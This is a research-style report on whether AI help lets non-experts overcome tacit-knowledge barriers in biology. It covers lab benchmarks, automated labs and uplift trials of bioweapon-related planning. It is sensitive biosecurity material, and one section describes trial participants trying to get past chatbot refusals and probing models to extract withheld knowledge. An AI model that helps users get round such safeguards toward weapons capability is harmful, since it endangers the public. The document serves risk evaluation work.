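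## What does laboratory work require that a written answer does not show?

The agents in those biology tests worked on data that others had already collected. Collecting data in a laboratory takes different skills, and specialists in biological weapons disagree about whether an AI system can teach those skills in words.

### Which parts of an experiment fit into words?

In a common teaching exercise, students give harmless bacteria a gene that makes them glow. Each student has to choose a method, find the materials, handle them, judge progress by eye, notice if something has gone wrong, and work out why.

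Text can convey almost everything needed to choose a method, since the choice mostly depends on knowing what other people have done and what would suit the available equipment. A written list also covers most of what someone needs to know about materials, although published lists leave things out. Asimov Press, a publisher of essays on biology, notes that seemingly trivial details, such as the brand of plastic tubes, often get lost.

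Handling is much harder to write down. The instruction "mix gently" is clear only to someone who has seen how gently to mix. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera stresses that delicate procedures need muscle memory and sense memory, which people mostly acquire from a mentor. Judging by eye is somewhere in between, because photographs help but a beginner's dish rarely looks quite like any of them.

Beginners can also fail to notice that anything is wrong. A student who loses most of a sample on Monday may see nothing unusual until the bacteria fail to glow on Thursday, and by then she has no reason to suspect Monday's work. Once somebody has noticed a problem and described it well, written advice is useful, because diagnosis depends largely on knowing what usually causes such problems.

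### Polanyi's idea and Collins's lasers

Knowledge that people can't put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, said in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For instance, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that science relies on tacit knowledge as well as on explicit methods, and that scientists pick it up through practice and tradition.

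In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser whose design was already in print. No one he studied built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had one working, and some people failed even with such contact. Even the experts were unaware of some of the details that made their lasers work. The length of certain wires turned out to be critical, but early builders who happened to use short ones didn't know this, so they couldn't have put it in an article or mentioned it to a visitor.

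Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which AI should affect very differently. Relational knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because it seemed too obvious or because the people who had it wanted to stay ahead of rivals. Somatic knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, such as knowing how clean a result has to be before colleagues will believe it. An LLM trained on thousands of theses, manuals and forum posts can probably supply a lot of relational knowledge. It can also describe how to practise a somatic skill, but people still have to practise it themselves.

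Collins studied only a handful of laboratories, when the laser was new. Manufacturers later sold such lasers ready-made, so a buyer no longer needed to know about the wires. In many areas of biology, commercial kits have similarly replaced steps that used to take a student months to master. A task can therefore come to require much less tacit knowledge without anybody learning to put that knowledge into words.

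### From lasers to weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement that newcomers took years to develop. They also pointed out that countries with good information about an existing bomb still had to redo much of the work. From this they concluded that if designers stopped designing and testing weapons, and retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb, even with all the documents still in the archives.

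The history of nuclear weapons is less decisive than it sounds, because a country that wants a bomb also has to produce the material for it. Soviet spies delivered a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, but it spent much of that time producing the plutonium.

For biology, the leading advocate of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says she began by asking why well-funded biological weapons programmes have struggled, even though the equipment is on sale because it also has civilian uses. If access to technology were the main barrier, such weapons should be easy to make. She looked for the explanation in an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes.

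Ouagrham-Gormley's main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent extensive written procedures and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the procedure to the site took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

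Ouagrham-Gormley draws two lessons from this for AI. First, every protocol needs adapting to local conditions such as the water, the equipment and what the staff already know, so even error-free instructions are only a starting point. Second, a user without basic skills can't tell good advice from bad. She also argues that no single person holds all the knowledge a weapons programme needs. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is in the way an organisation works. Secret programmes have particular trouble building this knowledge because secrecy hinders learning.

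This is strong evidence that documents alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about AI, because the staff in Kazakhstan couldn't ask their documents questions. An AI adviser that answers at any hour and can suggest what to change when the local water causes trouble is somewhere between a manual and a visiting colleague. The factory was also trying to manufacture on a large scale, which is a different problem from getting an experiment to work once, though Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that a weapon requires both. Veterans of any programme may also overrate their own skill when an interviewer asks what made it work.

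### The case against the barrier

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that we should stop assuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. Turner summarises their case in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026).

Brent and McKelvey argue that if tacit knowledge means what people can't easily put into words, then anything a model can put into words is not tacit, even if biologists used to call it that. They propose breaking "tacit knowledge" into separate capabilities and asking whether a model can give useful guidance on each one. They believe that it often can, and that the models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help. In their view, AI companies that relied on a tacit-knowledge barrier in their safety assessments underestimated the risk.

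They also offer a historical case of their own. Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, had no formal scientific training. He learned technically demanding chemistry from the internet, with no in-person teaching, and made a working bomb. He left notes on the problems he had met and how he got around them. Brent and McKelvey say his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations involved in work with animal viruses.

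Breivik's case refutes the claim that an untrained person can never do such work without an apprenticeship. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because those who gave up or injured themselves left no similar record to study. The comparison with virology is also debatable, because chemicals stay as they are in a jar, while living material can die or become contaminated overnight. This sensitivity is central to Ouagrham-Gormley's account. Breivik also had no LLM, so his case shows that persistence can replace a teacher, but not whether AI reduces the persistence needed.

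Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who led the work on the virology test, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces yourself. Harvard's Belfer Center says LLMs can help users substitute for tacit knowledge that took decades to acquire.

Scientists can also appeal to tacit skill as an excuse. The New York Times (2026) describes the "Mozart effect", the claim that listening to Mozart improves performance on mental tests. When other scientists couldn't reproduce it, the psychologist behind the claim said they weren't good enough at running experiments. In fact, there was little evidence of any effect. Someone who blames every failed experiment on a lack of unwritten skill has a theory that no experiment can refute. The same article describes efforts to record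 more of this unwritten skill, including a journal of filmed experiments, founded in 2006, and a website where scientists share and discuss protocols. AI systems can learn from such material too.

A small calculation suggests that both sides could be right. Imagine that a beginner has an even chance of getting each of the six parts of an experiment right, and that the parts are independent. She succeeds about 1.6% of the time:

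0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

If an adviser makes every part certain except the handling, and doesn't help with that, she succeeds 50% of the time, which is 32 times as often as before. If the handling were so delicate that she managed it only 5% of the time, the adviser would still improve her chances 32-fold, from 0.16% to 5%. So an AI system that teaches no manual skill could increase the danger enormously in relative terms, even while manual skill still limited what anyone achieved.

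That limit is less reassuring if people can make many attempts. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent, and practice should improve the odds. But a beginner who can't tell what went wrong may repeat the same mistake every time. Whether AI can diagnose failures therefore matters a lot, and several tests try to measure this.

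### Tests that come closer to the bench

One of the earliest is ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench question set that FutureHouse released in 2024. Each question presents a published protocol with a mistake introduced and describes the disappointing result, and the test-taker must identify a change that would fix it. The original questions are multiple choice. OpenAI also uses an open-ended version, for which the expert baseline is 54%. Specialists miss nearly half of those questions even with the whole protocol available, so a model could outscore them and still give unreliable advice. As on the virology test, the question already includes a description of the problem, which a beginner in the laboratory may be unable to notice or describe.

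The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models can write a protocol from scratch. Two grading models score each protocol out of ten for feasibility, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They write one in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours. To check the scores, the Institute had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory, and they proved feasible.

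That is better evidence than most question sets have. But a protocol can include every essential component and still need a lot of adapting to a particular laboratory. And if trained staff carried out the trials, their success shows that the text was sound, but not that a beginner could follow it.

The Institute's best-known laboratory result is that models are "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting. Like the 60% lead on general questions, this is a relative figure. Experts scored 44% on the Institute's biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored almost 90% more than that:

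0.44 × 1.9 ≈ 0.84

The best models therefore got roughly 84% of the marks, about 40 percentage points more than the experts. Their lead looks larger when measured by marks lost. The experts lost 56 in every 100, more than three times as many as the models, which lost about 16.

The Institute has also tested models on photographs, which bear more directly on judging by eye than these written questions do. It imitated a beginner asking for help by sending a picture, such as one of bacteria growing in a dish or the reading on an instrument. Until very recently, the models' answers were far worse than what a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could have given. In mid-2025, models for the first time beat the experts, who had scored between 42% and 64% depending on the task.

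A beginner who can send an AI adviser a photograph no longer has to describe what she sees, which weakens the claim that the adviser can't help with judgements made by eye. She still has to suspect that something is worth photographing and take a usable picture at the right moment. Some of the evidence also isn't visible, such as the resistance she feels when drawing up a liquid.

Other tests go beyond advice to the computer work that prepares for an experiment. The Institute asked models to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. By late 2025 the models could find the pieces they needed in online databases, even from vague instructions, but they struggled to complete the whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

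RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight LLM agents on designing DNA segments, working with a benchtop machine that makes DNA, and writing laboratory protocols. One target was the gene for a harmless protein that glows green, which biologists use as a marker. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent segments in some attempts. Occasional success means more for a DNA design than for advice on handling cells, because software can check a design in moments.

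SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one of the few tests that ended with a physical result. An AI agent wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs worked. Three runs are very few, since a procedure that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. SecureBio says that the test covers a small part of what a dangerous project would need, and that many barriers lie outside it. The test does show that the agent's written instructions were enough for this task, because the robot did the physical work.

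### Can machines replace the hands?

If robots can do the handling, people with access to them may no longer need tacit skill. The gap between computation and physical laboratory work was still "a significant constraint" in May 2026, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Several projects have tried to close this gap.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. It tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine cloning procedure, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and get bacteria to copy them. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 then proposed further changes. The scientists gave it no scientific guidance. The final version produced 79 times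 as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

A new way of joining the DNA gave only a 2.6-fold improvement, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to compete with the standard method for most uses. A simple change to a later step gave a 36-fold improvement. Biologists generally avoid handling the cells this way because they consider them too fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. Unwritten laboratory wisdom can therefore be wrong, and a newcomer who doesn't share it occasionally has an advantage.

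People did all the handling in the main experiment, so it tested GPT-5 on choosing methods and interpreting results. In a smaller experiment, a robot that took instructions in plain English did the handling instead. The robot and human scientists each ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The robot got roughly a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did. Colonies are the visible clumps of bacteria that show the procedure has worked. GPT-5's version improved results 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the scientists, but these similar ratios don't reflect the gap in colonies, because the robot got fewer with both versions.

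That tenfold gap is a rough measure of what the written procedure left out. OpenAI suggests that it came from imprecise handling of liquids, poor temperature control and "the nuances of manual cell handling techniques". Whether such a loss matters depends on the margin for error. Someone who expects 500 colonies can manage with 50. But if a person would get five on average, the robot would average half a colony and, assuming a Poisson distribution, would get none about 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the person.

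A larger project avoided the problem by using a purpose-built robotic laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes connecting GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology firm, to make a protein more cheaply. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40% compared with the best published result. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set that earlier record, called it "a pretty big deal". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* adds that the yield rose by 27% and the cost of the ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram.

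The cloning study had tried 57 variations. Robots made it possible to try over 600 times as many, and at that scale a system can find good mixtures without much practical knowledge of the material. "Cell-free" means that the protein forms in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells. The task suited this approach unusually well because nobody had to keep cells alive and an instrument could measure success as a number.

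People contributed mostly before the experiment started. Ginkgo's engineers had built the laboratory and its control software, and R&D World reports that GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis tools and information from earlier rounds. Before the robots ran each design, another program checked that it was scientifically sound and that the machines could physically do it. An experienced technician would make the same check by glancing at the plan. Programmers had put that knowledge into written rules, as Brent and McKelvey would predict, but it took a team of specialists to do this for one kind of experiment.

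The most autonomous laboratory so far is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in Nature on 4 November 2026. An earlier version of the work appeared as a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A person types a request, and AI agents plan the experiment, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. Robotic arms carry samples between more than 20 types of equipment.

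According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several protocols at once 3.2 times faster. It also identified a cancer mutation. In its longest demonstration, it stored digital data in DNA and read the data back without error. That run took 11,382 instrument operations, according to Nakamura's Japanese article *How Far Can AI Work in the Laboratory?* (2026).

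That is a remarkable number. If one failed operation had been enough to ruin the run, even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have left only a 32% chance of finishing:

0.9999¹¹³⁸² ≈ 0.32

The system probably didn't need to be that reliable, because it monitors the instruments and adjusts later steps to earlier results. People who store data in DNA also normally build in redundancy so that some errors don't matter. Noticing failure and recovering from it are among the hardest parts of bench work for a beginner, so the system's monitoring and adjustment may be a more important achievement than the robotic arms.

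People still restock AutoDNA's materials and maintain its machines. As Nakamura points out, the demonstration covered particular experiments in a facility that people had prepared for them. The team had to tell the agents what each instrument could do and how to operate it. A robotic laboratory like this still needs skilled people, but it needs them earlier in the process. An untrained person without access to one would still have to do the work by hand.

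Automated laboratories can also produce mistaken claims of success. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Robots had done the physical work, but the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned the results.

OpenAI has begun to test how much of a laboratory a model could run alone. For the GPT-6.2 system card, which Turner quotes, the company Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then check its own work. The task would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to do nearly every part of bench work without further guidance: design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle the samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data.

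All of it took place in a simulated laboratory, though, and one that was advanced and well resourced. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying. A model that fails in such favourable conditions would very likely fail in a real laboratory too, so a poor result would be fairly reassuring. A good result would be harder to interpret, because a simulation contains only the problems that its programmers thought to include. Collins's laser builders, for example, could not have included the effect of wire length in a simulator, because they didn't yet know that it mattered.

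## How do evaluators measure whether AI help lets non-specialists do more?

A simulated laboratory tests what a model can do on its own. Evaluators measure uplift, or how much a model helps a person, in a study much like a medical trial. One group has AI and the other doesn't, and most of the effort goes into making sure that this is the only important difference between them.

Most published uplift studies are computer-based trials, in which people answer questions, write plans or analyse data but do no bench work.

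### Who takes part, and what the control group gets

Evaluators first have to decide who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. Zhang and colleagues set no such minimum, and ten of their participants had studied subjects such as film, English and psychology. These two kinds of novice may gain different amounts from AI, because novices with some biology know better what to ask, although they have less to learn.

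Researchers then assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers could choose, keen chatbot users would probably pick the AI group, and their skill would look like uplift. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but small groups can still be unbalanced. Gupta's team therefore also tried to spread experienced LLM users equally across groups.

Evaluators can also compare people with themselves. Zhang's ten non-scientists alternated between working with LLMs and working without them. This removes differences in ability between groups, but anything participants learned from an LLM on one task could help them on the next task without one, which would make the measured uplift too small.

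The control group gets the internet because anyone planning harm already has it. Keeping AI out of that group is getting harder now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Zhang's team told controls to use a search tab that leaves those answers out. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a GPT-4 trial in which controls who used generative AI faced disqualification and a proctor watched the experts' screens. Participants always know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and disappointed controls may not try as hard.

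Measured uplift also depends on what sources the controls have. On one long virology task, Zhang's team gave everyone the published paper the task was based on. The controls scored 58.2% and the LLM group 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. This was the only one of the eight task sets on which the LLM group didn't come out ahead. The researchers suspect that finding the right source was the hardest part, and that handing out the paper had already taken care of it. If so, LLMs may provide much more uplift to people who have only the internet than to people who also have good help finding sources.

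### Tasks, graders and endpoints

Evaluators can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. In a computer-based trial, the proxy may be a set of exam questions or a written plan that nobody will carry out. Because even plans are sensitive, OpenAI used a different biological agent in each of its five tasks, so that nobody could combine the answers into one project. OpenAI also limited the number of participants, partly so that fewer people would see the material. This is one reason these trials tend to be small.

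Specialists should grade the work without knowing who had AI, because a grader who expects AI to help may see improvement that isn't there. In OpenAI's trial, a virologist with more than ten years of experience assessing biological threats graded the work, a second expert confirmed the grades, and a model checked them again. At Amazon, at least four experts graded each plan, and another joined when they disagreed widely.

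Blinding graders is never perfect, because AI-assisted answers look different. In Zhang's trial they averaged 92 words and the controls' averaged 41, so a grader could often guess which was which. Length can also affect scores, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether participants with GPT-4 knew more details or just wrote more of them down.

Researchers also need to fix their endpoint in advance. An endpoint is the result on which they will judge whether the AI helped. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, across five tasks, separately for experts and students. That makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is

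1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

When a study makes many comparisons, the standard correction divides the significance threshold by their number, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.1% for each of 50 comparisons. After a correction of this kind, none of OpenAI's differences was significant. But OpenAI notes in a footnote to its report that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its only endpoint beforehand, the same data would have supported the headline that GPT-4 helps.

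Before their trial, Gupta and colleagues decided to call uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant after correction and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used AI to write plans from scratch and when they used it to revise an existing plan. The largest average gain in accuracy that OpenAI reported was 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 9.8% of the range, so it would have narrowly missed the one-tenth threshold even if it had been statistically significant.

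### Refusals and bad prompts

A trial of a public chatbot also tests its safeguards and the participants' skill at getting around them. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and lost time trying to get past its refusals. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but their version also refused less often, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from their expertise.

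Whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the question. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should test it without them, while someone who wants to know the risk from the product on sale should leave them on.

Zhang's team reports that 89.6% of participants with LLMs showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure is uncertain because it comes from automated labelling of what participants wrote. The same method labelled 22% of the controls as having met LLM refusals, even though they had no LLM.

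Bad prompting can hide even more of what a model knows. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked 12 biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of releasing a hypothetical organism. He was an author of a long technical report on the subject that had not yet come out, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. Ten participants had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and they averaged 28.5 out of 100 after an hour. The two with only the web averaged 43.5. (Two people are far too few to show that Claude made things worse.)

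Esvelt then questioned the same model for 15 minutes, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80. The participants had mostly accepted the model's first, mistaken claims, whereas he kept asking for examples and telling it to reconsider. He acknowledges that he also knew which tangents to avoid, so his score is closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the grader, which is another reason not to take the exact scores seriously. Still, the model could provide information that ten trained biologists had failed to get from it.

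Evaluators can reduce this problem by training participants. OpenAI taught its participants useful prompts and common failures, and let them practise, but some people in the AI group still never used the model. Such trials therefore measure the effect of having access to AI, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it well.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and AI doubles the success rate. Whether the researchers notice depends on where the rate started. The standard error of the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

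√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/75 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/75)

A difference normally counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| True success rate, without and with AI | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 7.3 points | 2.7 | About 78% |
| 6% and 12% | 6 points | 4.6 points | 1.3 | About 25% |

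So the trial would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the doubling from 20% to 40%, but only a 25% chance of detecting the doubling from 6% to 12%. It would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase.

If the researchers observed exactly 6% and 12%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +15 points. AI might have slightly lowered the success rate, or it might have more than tripled it. It would be wrong to report this as "AI made no difference", but that mistake is easy to make with dangerous tasks because they are hard and few novices succeed at them. OpenAI objects to relying on significance tests here for a related reason. The tests mainly guard against false alarms, but when the question is whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect could do far more harm.

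### The trials of 2023 and 2024

The first well-known trials found no significant uplift. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two LLMs available in the summer of 2023. Eight specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The LLMs made no significant difference to the scores. According to Gupta and colleagues, *p* = 0.64, so if the LLMs had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise about 64% of the time.

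Each of the 12 main teams was meant to include someone with biology experience, so the study didn't test only novices. It was also very small, with four internet-only teams and eight with LLMs, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was nearly twice the typical spread in scores between teams. Mouton and colleagues thought that the mix of people in each team probably mattered much more than access to an LLM.

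They reported that planning an attack was beyond what the LLMs of the time could assist with, but warned that they hadn't measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes a stronger claim made when the report was published, that LLMs "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by such groups, which a study of fifteen teams can't establish.

OpenAI's trial had 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group got GPT-4. Out of 10, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI fairly described this as "at most a mild uplift", but comparing 25 people with 25 others could have detected only large effects. Participants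 spent 20 to 30 minutes on a typical task, and the model could not browse the web.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Later trials mostly point to larger effects. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, though even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 then showed notable uplift, which was partly why the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier trials as tiny, some with only eight to ten participants.

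Anthropic has since tested people who already have the expertise. Its late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran trials of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level participants. On a scale from zero to one, they averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

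With AI help, people with doctorates improved their score from 0.37 to 0.64. This gain of 27 points out of 100 is large, and it undermines the assumption that AI only helps beginners. They improved about 1.7-fold, less than the fourfold gains reported for novices, but a group that starts at 0.37 can't improve more than 2.7-fold even with perfect scores. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check these results, since the tasks are secret for good reason.

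The broadest novice trial, by Zhang's team, had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks. Those in the LLM group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times the original level. On the Virology Capabilities Test, controls scored 5.1% and the LLM group scored 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. The controls scored not far above guessing on the virology test, which suggests that the internet is of little help to people who don't understand the question.

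Novices with LLMs also outscored the experts, who got 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. Of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices scored lower than the experts on only one, which covered molecular biology techniques (25.3% versus 32.5%). But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question on these tests, three to six times the experts' limit.

The groups were small for such broad claims. Ten people did all the work on six of the sets, which had 206 questions in total, and mostly two people attempted each question. If one or two of the ten were unusually good with chatbots, their skill would raise many of the results. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long task each, with about 15 people per task. Luck is very unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 17%, but a different ten people could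 easily have produced a rise to 12% or 25%.

### What people fail to pass on

The LLMs usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, novices with LLMs scored 25.3% and the LLMs alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the older set of biology questions, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The novices could have closed most of the gap by copying a good model's answers.

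Part of the gap is an artefact, because researchers can pick out the best model afterwards, while a novice facing several models that disagree doesn't know which to believe. On the pathogen test, novices matched the average LLM almost exactly. But novices also discarded correct answers. About 83% of those with LLMs tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is useful for people who can recognise a correct answer, but those who can't will sometimes replace it with an incorrect one. Zhang's team found that novices who deferred more to the LLMs tended to score higher.

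The apparent exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best LLM alone scored 21.1%. The comparison used only 18 questions, so the novices led by about one question. A few participants had also found some of the exam's questions posted online.

A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it, because the person may fail to use the information the model can provide. Uplift could also grow without better models as people get more practice, which would help students and researchers but also determined attackers.

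### Why did Amazon find so little in biology?

The largest of these trials had more reassuring results for biology. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans with or without an unreleased model, divided into three groups of about 45 for each type of weapon. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards, the team retested the model and it no longer exceeded the limits.

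Good instruction didn't reliably produce uplift. Experts rated the model's teaching expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed, 68% of the radiological cases and 19% of the biological cases. The chemical and radiological scores are nearly the same, but only one of those two fields showed material uplift.

The biology result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's, because writing a complete plan is a different task from answering questions, and the models differed. Amazon's rule also makes uplift hard to declare, because it must appear in both new and revised plans. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. There could therefore be a moderate effect even when the finding under this rule is "no material uplift."

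The revision test, by contrast, could exaggerate uplift. One group wrote plans without AI on the first day and improved them with AI on the second. No group came back for a second day with only the internet, so some of any improvement may be due to the extra day. This flaw can't explain why biology showed no uplift.

### From a better plan to a working experiment

When AI improves a written plan, it has helped someone find, choose and organise information, but the improvement doesn't show that the person could carry out the plan. The graders' estimates of success are predictions that nobody can check by trying the plans out, so their accuracy is unknown.

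Average grades can also rise a long way before anyone has a plan that works, because one missing step can ruin a plan that earns most of the marks. In OpenAI's trial, only a 10 for accuracy counted as successful completion, and on four of the five tasks very few people reached even 9. But someone working at the bench may discover the missing step and ask about it, so a flawed plan doesn't prove that the project would fail.

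Copying is a bigger problem for using these trials to forecast laboratory performance. Zhang's team concluded that many of the LLM group's answers contained text written by the models. A pasted answer can earn full marks even if the person who pasted it doesn't understand it, but it doesn't show that they could do the laboratory work. The novices were also poor judges of their own accuracy. Those with LLMs who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls. A confident mistake that would lose one question in an exam can waste a week in a laboratory.

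These points suggest that written trials exaggerate how much AI would help in the laboratory. But because participants write their plans in advance, the trials also miss what may be AI's most useful contribution, answering questions as things go wrong. Without results from people doing physical work, evaluators can't tell which error is larger.

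## What happened when novices with AI help worked in real laboratories?

Very few published studies have tested how novices perform in a real laboratory with AI help. In the only large trial, novices who had AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than novices who had only the internet. This result surprised many specialists, and in November 2026 further analysis of the trial's records undermined the most popular explanation for it.

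### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at a US government research centre in New Mexico. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly split them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein that the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

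Three people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one person without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. However, one person in each group had completed every step without making any detectable protein, so the final totals were three with AI and two without.

Differences this small could easily be luck. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt. If AI made no difference, at least three of those four would still be in the AI group about a quarter of the time:

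(10 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 210 ≈ 0.26

There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and 55 of those ways include at least three from the AI group.

Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to measure it. A specialist also helped people in either group who got stuck. The control group therefore had better help than the internet, which probably made the measured effect of AI smaller.

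In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model that took camera input and spoke its answers. The researchers expected beginners to like this, but observed that most found it distracting and went back to reading text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that such a confident error can also make unsafe improvisation more likely. A written exam would probably miss this error because it depends on the machine in front of the user.

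OpenAI provided the AI models for the study, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### What the UK institute has and hasn't published

The UK AI Security Institute makes a stronger claim about novices, but it has published much less about how it tested them.

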